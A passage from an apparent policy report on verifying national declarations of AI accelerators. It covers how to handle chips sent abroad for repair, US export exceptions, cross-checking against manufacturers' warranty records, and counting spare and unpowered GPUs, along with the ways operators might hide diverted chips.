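If the repair depot is in another country, the sending state could keep the accelerator in its declaration, marked as temporarily abroad, or remove it while the receiving state adds it to its own.

Moving the entry to the receiving state would fit schemes such as Baker's, in which each state lists every chip in its territory. The receiving state's declaration would then match what inspectors found at the repair depot. But every repair would require states to record two international transfers, and if computing capacity were capped, moving the entries would create a loophole. A state that had reached its cap could send 900 H100s abroad for repair, buy 900 more, and exceed the cap when the first 900 were returned. While the broken chips were at the depot, they would also count toward the receiving state's cap.

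If the sending state kept the accelerators in its declaration, both states' totals would stay the same. But its inspectors have no access to the depot, so accelerators listed as under repair could be running in a data centre nearby. Inspectors in the receiving state might also find hundreds of unlisted modules at the depot and be unable to tell them from smuggled ones.

The sending state should count the accelerators, and the receiving state should list them separately as foreign units under repair, outside its own total. The verifier could then match the two lists by die identifier, and any accelerator on only one list would need an explanation. An accelerator that passed its closing date would count towards the receiving state's total until someone proved that it had been returned. If the receiving state had not joined the agreement, the sending state should have to provide more evidence,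 because there would be no second list.

To keep an accelerator's entry while it is abroad, the sending state needs an export record, a receipt from the depot, an import record on return and a check that the returned die is the one it sent. To transfer the entry, the two states need matching export and import records for both the outward and return journeys. Customs papers alone are weak evidence in either case. They describe a consignment and its value but don't normally identify dies, and the smugglers in the Hao Global case used false papers.

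Customs codes can show which shipments are declared as repairs. AVM Magazine, an aviation trade publication, gives a US tariff code for American goods that return for repair, which also covers some foreign goods that left the United States less than three years earlier. Receiving countries may soon have better records. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If the requirement covers replacements, a verifier could compare those imports with the operators' exchange reports.

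US rules on firearms are a good model for the paperwork. eCFR's *§ 740.10 License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)* covers certain firearms that enter the United States temporarily for repair. The importer must give customs a full list with models, serial numbers, quantities and values, name the repairer, and state that the shipment will leave again. The exporter presents the import papers again when the firearms leave. A similar form for accelerators would need a die identifier where the firearms list gives the calibre.

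The firearms may stay for one year or the time the repair takes, whichever is shorter. Other US-origin defence items can stay in the country for up to four years for servicing, according to LegalFix's *§ 123.4 Temporary import license exemptions*. Four years could be an accelerator's whole working life, so the 90-day maximum would be much more suitable.

### When a different chip comes back

Suppose the example operator sends an H100 with die 17 to a foreign depot. The depot finds that the H100's memory has failed and replaces the whole package, including the die. Five weeks later the operator receives the same board with die 42. Customs records show one H100 leaving and one arriving, and the board's serial number matches. The operator discovers the change only when it reads the die's identifier.

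The operator should report an exchange of die 17 for die 42. The depot's country has to remove die 42 from its own stock and add die 17, which it had listed as a foreign unit under repair. Die 17 stays in that stock until the depot documents its destruction. Both countries' totals stay the same after the exchange, for example at 104,000 and 500 accelerators.

If the operator reports only that its accelerator has returned, its declaration will still list die 17 as back home. The depot's country will probably delete die 17 from its repair list, so neither country's records will show that the package is still at the depot, where someone might get it working again. The operator's next inspection would find die 17 missing and die 42 present with no record of its origin.

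### US export rules on repair

Sending an accelerator across a border for repair may also require permission under export law. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of advanced accelerators under classification 3A090 and of servers containing them under 4A090. A "license exception" lets an exporter ship without applying for a licence if the shipment meets set conditions.

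eCFR's *§ 740.2 Restrictions on all License Exceptions*, as it stood in July 2026, limits which license exceptions are available for advanced chips. The limits apply to shipments to most countries in three groups of concern, and to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. The available exceptions include License Exception RPL, for servicing and replacement, and License Exception TMP, for temporary exports, though TMP can be used only for inspection, testing, calibration and repair.

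| Route | What the exporter may ship | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| RPL, replacement part | A part to repair equipment that someone exported lawfully | The old part is destroyed abroad or returned promptly |
| RPL, servicing | An item going back to its user after repair | The repair has not improved its basic performance |
| RPL, whole-unit replacement | A replacement for a defective item exported under a licence or other authorization | The old item is destroyed or returned before the replacement leaves or promptly afterwards |
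| TMP, repair abroad | An item going abroad for repair | It returns within one year |

A single H100 module probably qualifies as a part of a server, since the RPL text gives a circuit board with its components as an example of a part. The text excludes major subsystems made up of several such assemblies, so a board carrying eight GPU modules might not qualify. Replacements must be one for one and can't improve performance, which rules out using RPL to replace an H100 with an H200 or to carry out a hardware refresh.

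The exchange with die 42 shows how the legal categories differ from those a register needs. If an American depot put a new package on the operator's old board, it could apparently return the board as a serviced item with replacement parts. If the depot also replaced the board, that would count as replacing the whole unit, which has stricter conditions. The register should record an exchange in both cases.

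Under RPL, nobody may export spare parts to stock a foreign depot. An exporter may only replenish spares that were authorised to accompany the original equipment, as technicians use them. Four-hour delivery outside the United States must therefore rely on stock that reached the destination country by another legal route. RDP's *Day-2 Operations for Rack-Scale AI* (2026) claims that waiting for a replacement to clear customs can turn a four-hour repair into a two-week outage. RDP sells locally serviced hardware in India, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the delay, but operators do have good reason to want spares nearby.

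RPL doesn't define "promptly", so Nvidia's ten-day contract term is more precise than the law. A foreign customer might also satisfy Nvidia by keeping the faulty module and paying for the replacement, but that wouldn't meet RPL's condition that someone destroy or return the old part. The replacement would then seem to need a licence if one is required for that destination. A customer that Nvidia has allowed to keep a faulty module would have to destroy it to satisfy RPL.

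Extra conditions apply to countries in Country Group D:1, which BIS treats as national security concerns. Only the firm that held the original licence may return a serviced item, and the user and purpose must be unchanged. A whole-unit replacement must happen within the warranty period or within 12 months of the original delivery, whichever is shorter. The accelerator in this report's opening example failed after fourteen months, which would have been too late. These conditions expressly do not apply to China, although it belongs to the group. Other rules may still block a shipment there, and few of the H100s in China are likely to meet the requirement that the original export was lawful.

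BIS's *§ 740.9 Temporary imports, exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) (TMP)* (2024) is designed for an accelerator that will return to the United States. To keep an item abroad for more than a year, the owner must apply at least 90 days before the year ends, and an extension can't run past four years from the original export. Selling or disposing of the item abroad generally requires a licence. If an American operator had sent die 17 abroad under TMP and received die 42 in return, the operator would probably need further authorization to leave die 17 at the depot.

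These exceptions produce less evidence than a verifier would want. RPL requires exporters of certain military and security equipment to record the type of repair, the item's location, the recipient's name and address, and certification that the old item was destroyed or returned. Those requirements don't cover advanced chips, though exporters must still keep ordinary export records. Extending the RPL requirements to 3A090 items and adding die identifiers would give verifiers most of what they need to check an exchange made abroad.

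### The November 2026 rule

The interim rule that took effect on 19 November makes the repair exceptions more important. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), exporters now need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the recipient qualifies as US-headquartered. Shipping a replacement H100 to an operator in Malaysia that doesn't qualify therefore requires a licence or a valid exception. RPL and TMP are not among the two exceptions that Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists as removed by the rule, so they probably remain available, but an exporter should check the amended regulations before relying on them.

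RPL allows a whole unit to be replaced only if the defective one was exported under a licence or other authorization. It is unclear whether accelerators that reached these five countries before November without needing either would qualify. The provision for parts requires only that the original export was lawful, so replacing one module inside a server looks safer than replacing the server.

Shipments to US-headquartered recipients are exempt from the licence requirement but must be reported. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips And Data Centers* (2026), the recipients must report every month, while Morrison Foerster says the exporter or whoever transfers the chips must report. If the reports include replacement modules, they could help check the operators' own entries.

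The rule can also affect accelerators that are already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre needs authorization if it begins to provide more than 12 million TPP, about 758 H100s, to companies based in China or certain other countries. RPL requires the equipment under repair to still be in lawful use, so a repairer that ships a replacement to such a site from a third country should check how the operator uses its accelerators now.

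### Where the repair depots are

There is no known public list of the main repair depots for AI accelerators. Nvidia's terms don't give addresses, and in some countries an agent handles returns for the company. Nvidia pays for shipping both ways if the customer uses an approved carrier and the goods are cleared for export, so some returns evidently cross borders.

Nvidia supplies a return label with each replacement module, so operators learn where to send the one being replaced. A verifier could require operators to include this address in every repair report, and would know within a few months which depots received the most accelerators. The address might only be a collection point, so each depot should also have to report where it sends modules next.

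## Checking declarations against manufacturers' warranty records

When an operator returns a faulty accelerator under warranty, the maker keeps its own record of the return. A verifier can compare this record with the operator's change reports. The maker has good reason to keep it accurate, because every free replacement costs the maker money. But the maker learns of a failure only if someone makes a claim, so its records of a fleet are incomplete.

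### What the records contain and how to match them

There is no known public description of Nvidia's return database. *Chip Failures, GPU-Weighted*, a set of unreviewed research notes drawing on interviews with Nvidia staff, describes employees checking a unit's serial number and warranty status before approving a return. A manufacturer would probably need most of the other facts in the table too, if only to prevent fraud.

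| Maker's record | What the verifier compares it with |
|---|---|
| Serial number of the faulty unit | Board serial number and die identifier in the operator's list |
| Buyer and original shipping date | First owner in the register |
| Reported fault | Symptoms in the operator's failure report |
| Collection address and return date | Site and date in the operator's repair report |
| Serial number of the replacement | New entry in the operator's list |

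The result of the repair may be in another company's files. According to the same notes, contract manufacturers in Asia do the repairs and track them in spreadsheets. A verifier may have to ask these manufacturers whether a board went back with a new die.

Matching can start with the RMA number, since both sides have it, and then move to the serial numbers. The dates will differ by the few days each module spends in transit. Suppose that once all late entries are in, the example operator has reported 900 failures for a quarter and the maker lists 905 returns from that operator. The totals nearly agree, but only 880 serial numbers appear on both lists. That leaves 25 returns the operator didn't report and 20 reported failures that never led to a return.

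### What each mismatch may mean

The verifier should look up the 25 unreported returns in the operator's last declaration. If an accelerator is listed as "installed", someone probably forgot to file a report. If it has never been listed, the operator may have been running undeclared hardware. The second kind of mismatch is the most useful, because inspections based on the operator's own list would miss that hardware.

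An operator can avoid exposure by never making warranty claims on its hidden accelerators. If it had 4,000 hidden H100s and 1% to 5% failed each year, it would give up 40 to 200 free replacements a year, worth roughly $1.2 million to $6.2 million at the 2025 price. All 4,000 would have cost about $125 million. A government or large company could easily afford the loss, so this check will mostly catch careless operators.

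The 20 failures without a return may involve accelerators that are out of warranty or that the operator chose to keep. Some may still be running. *Chip Failures, GPU-Weighted* describes large cloud companies leaving replacements in their boxes for weeks or months because the team using a server won't accept an interruption. The verifier can ask to see the failed accelerators. An operator that can't produce them and has passed up free replacements may have sold working accelerators and reported them as broken.

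A return may also come from a country where the operator has declared no site. The module could have passed through a server maker or a regional collection point, been sold by the operator, or been diverted and then sent back through a third country. The manufacturer's customer records do not reliably show where it should have been. Nvidia (2025) warns in a quarterly filing that shipping locations may differ from customers' headquarters, and estimates that end customers in the United States and Europe accounted for 86% of that quarter's data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers. The verifier should use the carrier's delivery and collection addresses instead.

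### When a fleet returns too few accelerators

A large fleet with hardly any returns may not contain all the accelerators its owner declares. If *N* accelerators are under warranty, a fraction *r* needs replacing each year and failures are independent, the probability of no returns in *t* years is:

P(no returns) = e^(−*N* × *r* × *t*)

Avellar uses the Delta study's overall replacement rate of about 0.45% a year. This is lower than the 1% to 5% estimated earlier for large fleets, so false alarms are less likely. At that rate, a holder with 1,000 H100s has a 1% chance of making no returns in a year. A holder needs about 670 accelerators for that chance to fall below 5%.

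At the same rate, 100,000 accelerators would produce 450 returns a year. But that rate is based on only six replacements, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 160 to 980 returns. Fewer than 160 would therefore justify an inquiry, unless most of the fleet was out of warranty.

The test can't detect a modest diversion. If the operator has 100,000 H100s installed and 3% normally fail each year, it should return 3,000 to the manufacturer. If it had secretly moved 4,000 elsewhere, it would return 2,880, which is 120 fewer. But if the assumed failure rate were off by a tenth, the expected number would change by 300, more than twice as much. Comparing fleets of the same model and age would reduce this error, but probably not enough.

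Recalls also complicate the comparison. *Chip Failures, GPU-Weighted* cites one interviewee who said that about 90% of Nvidia's repairs apply engineering changes or recalls, often to many units at once. If this is roughly right, the number of returns depends heavily on which production batches an operator bought. The maker's records should therefore distinguish recalls from individual failures.

A dishonest owner could explain a lack of warranty returns by claiming that the chips are in storage. At a return rate of 0.45% a year, the 16,856 accelerators that the servers in the Super Micro case may have held should have produced about 76 returns a year if they were in use. If the owner said the servers were sitting in a warehouse, no one would expect those returns.

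### Accelerators that leave no warranty record

Nvidia's limited warranties last one to three years, according to Warranty Week's *Discrete GPU Warranty Expenses* (2026), although some customers buy longer cover. A three-year warranty would have expired before lost connections peaked on Titan. Independent maintenance companies service many older machines, and a verifier could ask these companies for records too. But if an operator repairs or scraps accelerators on site, there may be no outside record.

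Resale can leave a manufacturer with no record of who operates an accelerator. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists distributors and server makers among its direct customers, so the buyer in Nvidia's records may never have run the accelerator. Avellar explains that distributors usually sell to resellers, which are smaller firms scattered around the world. *Chip Failures, GPU-Weighted* reports that Nvidia's data-centre warranties typically don't pass to a new owner, so second-hand buyers may have no claim to make. An accelerator can therefore disappear from warranty records at resale and keep working for years.

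Owners of smuggled accelerators have a reason not to send them back to Nvidia, and unofficial repair shops in China give them an alternative. Companies that design accelerators for their own use, such as Google with its TPUs, have no outside seller to return failed ones to under an ordinary product warranty. A verifier would need their internal repair tickets, which come from the same company as the declaration. Delivery records from the firms that make the chips and boards would be a better check on how many were bought, but not on what happened to them afterwards.

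Avellar describes a way to get returns from accelerators that haven't failed. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and require the owners to ship those accelerators to a nearby US embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff would check them and send them back, and BIS could lend replacements in the meantime. If the example operator had lost 4,000 of its 104,000 H100s, 100 such requests would have a 98% chance of naming at least one of them:

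1 − (100,000 ÷ 104,000)^100 = 0.98

The embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a replica or a transferred label. The scheme also requires a registry that already lists each accelerator's current owner.

### Nvidia's warranty accounts

Nvidia's published accounts contain the only official public figures on its warranty claims, and these are in dollars. Each year the company adds money to a reserve for expected claims and uses part of it to settle actual ones. The table combines figures from the annual report with the latest half-year figures from Nvidia (2026).

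| Period (US$ million) | Opening reserve | Added | Used | Closing reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024, to 28 January 2024 | 82 | 278 | 54 | 306 |
| Fiscal 2025, to 26 January 2025 | 306 | 1,203 | 219 | 1,290 |
| Fiscal 2026, to 25 January 2026 | 1,290 | 2,474 | 957 | 2,807 |
| First half of fiscal 2027, to 26 July 2026 | 2,807 | 720 | 589 | 2,938 |

Warranty Week gives different totals for 2025: $894 million in claims and a year-end reserve of $8.22 billion. The claims figure is correct for the four quarters that ended on 26 October 2025 (147 + 80 + 156 + 511 = 894), while Nvidia's fiscal year ended three months later. The reserve figure appears to be a mistake. It equals the sum of four successive quarter-end balances:

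1,290 + 2,080 + 2,144 + 2,707 = 8,221

Adding these balances counts much of the same money several times. The reserve at the end of fiscal 2026 was $2.81 billion.

The amount used more than quadrupled between fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026, but the number of failed accelerators didn't necessarily rise as much. Nvidia was selling more hardware, and Warranty Week thinks tariffs and a memory shortage also made the average repair more expensive. More than half of the year's spending fell in one quarter, August to October 2025. A recall could explain this, though the accounts don't state a cause.

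Calculating the number of failed accelerators from these totals requires knowing what each claim cost. If the average claim cost Nvidia $3,000, $957 million would cover 319,000 claims, but at $30,000 it would cover only 31,900. Actual costs probably vary widely, because replacing a connector costs far less than replacing a module. *Chip Failures, GPU-Weighted* reports that Nvidia can salvage only about 60 of every 100 returned units and must replace the rest.

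Nvidia doesn't separate accelerators from its other products when it reports additions to its warranty liabilities. It attributes most of the additions to its Compute & Networking segment, which includes network equipment and computers for cars and robots. The additions are estimates of future claims, so they can rise before anything has failed. The totals also omit repairs paid for by server makers or by companies that sell graphics cards under their own warranties.

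BGR's *Nvidia's Newest GPUs Are Costing 1,000% More In Warranty Claims* mistakes dollars for units when it takes Warranty Week's claims rate of 0.90% to mean that Nvidia paid a claim on nearly one in every hundred GPUs sold. The rate is the amount spent on claims in one quarter divided by that quarter's sales revenue. If Nvidia sold 100 GPUs at $30,000 each, 0.90% of the revenue would be $27,000, enough for nine repairs at $3,000 each or not quite one replacement at full price. Many of the faulty GPUs would also have been sold in earlier quarters.

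A verifier should ask Nvidia for the number of returned accelerators by model and quarter. Even without serial numbers, it could compare these figures with the total returns that all operators had reported. If Nvidia had received many more than the operators reported, some of the extra returns would probably have come from undeclared holders.

### Who would hold the records

Scher and colleagues propose that governments collect sales records for the previous few years from chipmakers, including Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server manufacturers. National authorities would compare the complete records with declared clusters, while international inspectors would spot-check limited samples. Warranty records could be handled the same way. Baker and colleagues suggest following random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, and warranty records would fill part of the gap in those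 checks between sale and scrapping.

Another possibility is a central body. Scher and Thiergart propose that key companies in the chip supply chain register their production facilities with a central verifier, which could also receive return records. For the United States, Avellar suggests BIS could run a registry and let accredited private auditors do much of the checking, but no accreditation system exists yet. BIS's general record-keeping rules don't require exporters to keep inventory logs, although one class of approved foreign data centres must keep them and report twice a year.

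Companies would object to sharing complete records. Nvidia's filings identify its largest customers only by letter, such as the "Customer A" that provided 22% of revenue in the quarter to October 2025. Its return records would disclose the customers' names, roughly how many accelerators they run and which models fail most often, all of which competitors could use.

A rival state would doubt that the maker's records were complete. China might suspect Nvidia of omitting returns from secret American data centres, and the United States might suspect Huawei of doing the same for China. Inspectors could compare the maker's records with those of carriers and contract manufacturers, some of which are in other countries. The maker could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its records each month, as Cankaya proposes for TSMC's archive. Neither measure would help much if a government persuaded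 both the maker and the operator to leave out the same accelerators from the start, so warranty records are better evidence of a company deceiving its own government than of one government deceiving another.

### Comparing lists without disclosing them

A third party can find the mismatches without seeing either list in full. Hashing the serial numbers would not protect the lists, because serial numbers are short and follow patterns. An ordinary GPU can hash every possible twelve-digit number in under an hour and look for matches.

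Cryptographers have a better method, called private set intersection. In one version, the maker chooses a secret number *a* and the operator chooses a secret number *b*. They turn each serial number *s* into a large number H(*s*), and then:

1. The maker raises each H(*s*) on its list to the power *a* and sends the results to the operator, which raises them to the power *b*.
2. The operator raises the numbers on its own list to the power *b* and sends them to the maker, which raises them to the power *a*.
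3. Both send the final results to the third party, with a row number for each entry.

Both companies do the arithmetic modulo a very large prime, which makes it impractical to work backwards to H(*s*). The order of the two steps makes no difference:

(H(*s*)^*a*)^*b* = (H(*s*)^*b*)^*a*

An accelerator on both lists therefore produces the same final number twice. In the earlier example, the third party would find 880 matches, 25 entries only on the maker's list and 20 only on the operator's. It would ask the companies to disclose only those 45 serial numbers.

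The third party could look for undeclared holders by repeating the comparison between the maker's full list of returns and every operator's current and past declarations. A return that matched no declaration would be for an undeclared accelerator. Many of these returns would not indicate a violation, since small holders may not have to file declarations.

The companies would have to agree on a format first, because a missing zero or an extra hyphen produces a completely different number. The method also doesn't verify that either list is true. The third party would still need to check a sample of entries against original documents, such as carriers' receipts. The sample would need to include some matches, in case both companies had entered the same false return.

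## Counting spare and switched-off accelerators

Large operators may keep thousands of accelerators they have never switched on, either as spares or because a data centre has no electricity for them yet. Makers receive no warranty claims for these accelerators, and a verifier who estimates an operator's stock from its power use or running clusters will miss most of them.

| Type of idle stock | Who holds it | Why the verifier would miss it |
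|---|---|---|
| Hot spare: installed and switched on, but without work | The operator | It uses little power and belongs to no running job |
| Cold spare: boxed at the data centre | The operator | It uses no power and is not in a server |
| Regional depot stock | The maker, a server manufacturer or a logistics firm | It is away from any data centre and may serve several operators |
| Vendor-owned spare at a customer's site | The customer, though the vendor owns it | It uses no power, and each company may expect the other to declare it |
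| New accelerator waiting for power | The buyer or a warehouse company | Nobody has connected it yet |

Power readings are too imprecise to reveal even hot spares. *What are dark GPUs* (Singh, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPUs use about 40% of the electricity in frontier AI data centres at peak operation. If the true share at the example operator's site were 42%, an estimate based on 40% would miss about 4,800 of its 100,000 installed H100s, more than its whole stock of 4,000 spares. Hot spares also add little to the reading, because an idle H100 uses perhaps 100 watts, compared with up to 700 at full load.

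The rules should specify who declares spares that are held in depots or owned by vendors. Nvidia's four-hour replacement service implies that someone stores modules close to customers, and some of those modules may be in the customers' own buildings. The company that has the accelerator on its premises should count it, because its technicians could install it within minutes. The vendor should also list that accelerator, but outside its own total, so that the verifier can match the two entries.

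### How many spares an operator needs

In the Delta study, Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long training job that used all 608 of Delta's H100s and could make progress only when all of them were working. They set the recovery time after a failure at 2.2 hours, the average for Delta's H100 servers. To keep the job available 99.9% of the time, the operator would need 31 extra GPUs, or 5% more. If recovery took five minutes, the operator would need 2% more.

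The team's earlier preprint gives a higher range, 5% to 20%. Cui and colleagues got the upper figure by simulating a job on 800 GPUs with a 1% chance of a GPU failure each hour and a 40-minute recovery time. The example operator, with 100,000 installed H100s, could use the two papers to justify anything from 2,000 to 20,000 spares. Both papers estimate how many spares a job would need and don't count the spares operators actually keep.

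A percentage calculated for a small cluster may also be too high for a large one, because random variation matters less as the number of servers grows. Delta's H100 servers, which have four GPUs each, were out of service 0.7% of the time. Suppose the example operator's 12,500 eight-module servers are out of service twice as often. On average 175 would be down, and if they fail independently, the number that the operator must cover to be safe 99.9% of the time is about:

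175 + 3.1 × √175 ≈ 216 servers, or 1,728 H100s

The formula's estimate is 1.7% of the fleet. It is rough and probably too low, since for Delta the formula gives 17 GPUs where the simulation gave 31. The operator also needs about 410 H100s to stand in for modules awaiting replacement, if 5% of the fleet needs replacing each year and each exchange takes 30 days. That brings the total to about 2,100 spares, or 3,900 if the formula's result is doubled to be safe. A pool of 4,000 is therefore plausible, but 10,000 would need an explanation, because idle spares are expensive. Cui and colleagues calculate that keeping an extra 5% as spares would cost over $1 million a month for a cluster of 1,000 servers.

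Spares come in larger units when the operator buys whole racks. A GB200 NVL72 rack has 18 trays of four GPUs, so a technician who replaces one faulty GPU may have to remove three working ones with it. An operator could also run its jobs on 64 of the 72 GPUs and keep the other two trays as hot spares. Across 1,000 racks, 8,000 GPUs, or 11% of the total, would then appear in no job record. Operators may well keep spares differently, so a verifier should ask each one how it does so.

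### Accelerators waiting for electricity

Stocks of new accelerators waiting for power could be far larger than any spare pool. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that his problem was a lack of "warm shells" to plug chips into, rather than the supply of chips, as TechRadar reported. These are empty data-centre buildings that already have power and other infrastructure, according to Techzine's *Satya Nadella*. He spoke of having "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory", which does not indicate how many.

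In October 2026, Singh, citing internal emails seen by Business Insider, wrote that Amazon's cloud division had expected to receive about $5 billion worth of Nvidia GB300 racks in August and about $3 billion worth the following month. It was storing some of the equipment in warehouses until power became available. According to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On*, a spokesperson defended keeping finished hardware close to where it would be installed and said Amazon had systems for tracking it. The article also cautions that the emails don't show that all the racks were idle.

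At an assumed price of $4 million per rack, the August deliveries would have included 1,250 racks, or 90,000 GPUs. Even if only a tenth had to wait, 9,000 GPUs would have been in warehouses that a list of Amazon's data centres might not include.

Accelerators may wait a long time in storage for a data centre to be ready. *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* (Sims, 2026) reports that analysts at Sightline Climate expect delays or cancellations for 30% to 50% of the AI data centres planned for the United States in 2026, and that a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. A GB300 rack needs up to 142 kilowatts, so a delay to 100 megawatts of capacity could leave about 700 racks, with 50,000 GPUs, in storage.

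Chipmakers may not know how many of their chips are waiting to be installed. The Week's *Data centers* quotes Asa Fitch of The Wall Street Journal as suggesting that they can't accurately tell how much data-centre capacity is under construction. Announced plans don't provide a count either. Amazon and Nvidia said in August that they would deploy two million more GPUs in 2027 and 2028, but IBTimes UK points out that this is a plan and doesn't show what is installed.

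A buyer should therefore declare accelerators when it or its warehouse company receives them. The entry should have the status "awaiting power" and give the warehouse's address, the intended data centre and the expected installation date. If that date keeps slipping, the verifier has a reason to visit the warehouse.

### What 4,000 spares could do as one cluster

The example operator's 4,000 spares amount to 4,000 H100-equivalents, 250 times the level at which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues starts to regulate clusters. Suppose all of them work, run without interruption for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) and achieve 40% of the H100's peak speed at 16-bit precision:

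4,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

This is 12 times the 10²⁴ operations at which the draft would ban training, and about three times the computation that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. At the faster training speed they assume, the spares could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

To turn boxed modules into a working cluster, however, the operator would also need 500 eight-module servers, a fast network and about 5 megawatts of power, assuming 10 kilowatts per server, plus cooling. An order for 500 servers without accelerators would be unusual. Baker suggests that a verifier monitor purchases of data-centre equipment, which might reveal such an order.

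Racks waiting for power would be easier to misuse because they already contain the servers and the links between their GPUs. Fifty-six GB300 racks hold 4,032 GPUs, each faster than an H100. An operator that obtained 8 megawatts of power, suitable cooling and a network to join the racks could start using them without ordering any servers.

### Three ways to count spares

The simplest rule is to count every accelerator, wherever it is stored. The example operator would declare 104,000 H100s, and relabelling an accelerator as a spare would not change the total. Operators could object that this penalises them for being prepared. Under a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents, the example operator could install only 96,000 if it wanted to keep its 4,000 spares. Negotiators could address this by setting the cap at 104,000, which would leave room for the spares while still requiring operators to declare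 them.

Counting every accelerator also fits the draft by Scher and colleagues, whose main text makes no exception for those that are switched off. The draft counts broken accelerators, so it would be odd to exclude working ones stored in boxes.

Another rule would let each operator leave spares uncounted, up to a set percentage of its chips. This would save paperwork, but at 5% the example operator could have 5,000 undeclared H100s. The same allowance would exempt about a million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide. Negotiators would also have trouble agreeing on the percentage, since someone could cite the Delta preprint to support 20%.

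A percentage allowance also limits only how many spares an operator has at one time. The example operator could secretly sell 5,000 uncounted H100s, buy another 5,000 and sell those too, without exceeding its allowance or changing its declaration. A percentage is therefore better used to decide when to ask questions. If an operator's spares exceeded 5% of its installed accelerators, it would have to explain why it needed them.

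Under a third rule, the operator would list its spares but leave them out of its capacity total while they remained under seal. It would report each withdrawal, and the withdrawn accelerator would count toward the total from that day. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a close precedent. Baker notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency was to monitor the areas where Iran stored its excess centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran could take centrifuges out of storage to replace failed ones.

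One seal on the whole storeroom would be impractical, because the operator could need 25 spares a day if 9% of its H100s failed each year. The operator could instead keep about 200 on an open shelf, enough for a week, and the other 3,800 in sealed crates of 50, opening a crate about every two days. The accelerators on the open shelf would count towards the operator's capacity.

Sealing would be easier for racks waiting for power, since one seal could cover 72 GPUs and nobody would need to break it for months. But a seal can only show that someone has opened a crate or rack. Inspectors would still have to check the contents before sealing it, and they would need a camera or regular visits to discover a broken seal promptly.

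The best arrangement is to list every accelerator and count it towards the total, but exempt only sealed accelerators from capacity caps. Small holders could skip the seals, because a company with 24 H100s and one spare would gain almost nothing from the exemption.

### How spares can hide missing accelerators

A large spare pool gives an operator an easy explanation for a missing accelerator. If inspectors can't find an accelerator in its declared server, the operator can claim that it was moved to the spare pool. If a spare's box in the storeroom is empty, the operator can claim that a technician installed the accelerator yesterday and hasn't filed the report yet.

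Such explanations will often be true. If the operator reported withdrawals only once a month, hundreds of spares could be in servers but not yet reported, which would make it hard to notice that 50 H100s had been stolen or secretly sold. The operator should therefore report withdrawals by the next business day, although monthly reports are enough for working accelerators that move to the spares shelf.

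The operator could also invent failures. Suppose that in one quarter it installs 900 spares to replace failed H100s and secretly sells another 500 spares. If it reports 1,400 failures, its records will account for all 1,400 spares. But it has only 900 failed modules to return to the maker, so the other 500 should still be in its storeroom. It might put dead H100s bought as scrap there instead. Inspectors can't read the identifier of a dead die, so they should compare the board numbers of failed modules with those in earlier declarations.

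### Inspecting a store

Before a visit, the verifier needs a list of every place where the operator keeps accelerators, including depots and warehouses that other companies run. Inspectors should visit nearby storage sites at the same time or compare die identifiers across visits, so that the operator can't show them the same spares twice. They should count working and failed modules separately and match each spare withdrawn since the last visit to the accelerator it replaced.

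The Super Micro case suggests that inspectors should choose which boxes to open and test some of the modules inside instead of relying on labels. Full racks are harder to test because a warehouse is unlikely to have the power or liquid cooling to run one. Inspectors may have to take individual trays to a test site.

The storage building needs checking too, and Baker would have inspectors verify its layout to make sure nobody is using it as a data centre. They could look for cooling equipment and network cables, and check the size of the electricity supply. A warehouse with a 100-kilowatt connection could not run even one GB300 rack at full load, but a 5-megawatt connection could power all 4,000 of the example operator's spares.

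## Estimating replacement dates from depreciation schedules

A planned refresh can remove more accelerators from a fleet in one year than failures remove in several, so a verifier needs to know roughly when to expect one. Companies' published accounts seem to indicate a date, because they include estimates of how long the companies will use the servers they buy. Companies use this estimate, called the useful life, to calculate depreciation, which spreads the cost of equipment over its years of use.

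Most large buyers charge the same amount each year, known as straight-line depreciation. For $10 billion of servers:

six-year life: $10 billion ÷ 6 = $1.67 billion a year

five-year life: $10 billion ÷ 5 = $2 billion a year

The company pays the same price for the servers either way, but the shorter life lowers its pre-tax profit by about $330 million in each of the first five years. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) points out that a company that changes its estimate applies the new life from then on and doesn't restate earlier years. If the company cut the life from six years to five when the servers were three years old, it would have $5 billion left to charge over two years, or $2.5 billion a year, but it might still remove the servers on the same day as it would have without the change.

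### Useful lives at six large owners

Amazon raised its estimate of its servers' useful life from four years to five in 2022 and to six in 2024. It then cut the estimate back to five years for some servers and network equipment, starting in January 2025. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* attribute the cut to faster technological change, particularly in AI. The change added $1.4 billion to the company's depreciation for 2025.

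In the same month, Meta did the opposite and extended the useful life of most of its servers and network equipment to 5.5 years. This lowered its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and raised its profit by $2.59 billion, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. The table also covers Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in GPUs. The Oracle figures come from filings quoted in Clapham's *Amazon's AI Reality Check* (2025).

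| Company | Latest known useful life of servers | Recent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Five to six years | Four to five in 2022; five to six in 2024; some back to five in 2025 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most | Extended in 2025 from a range of four to five years |
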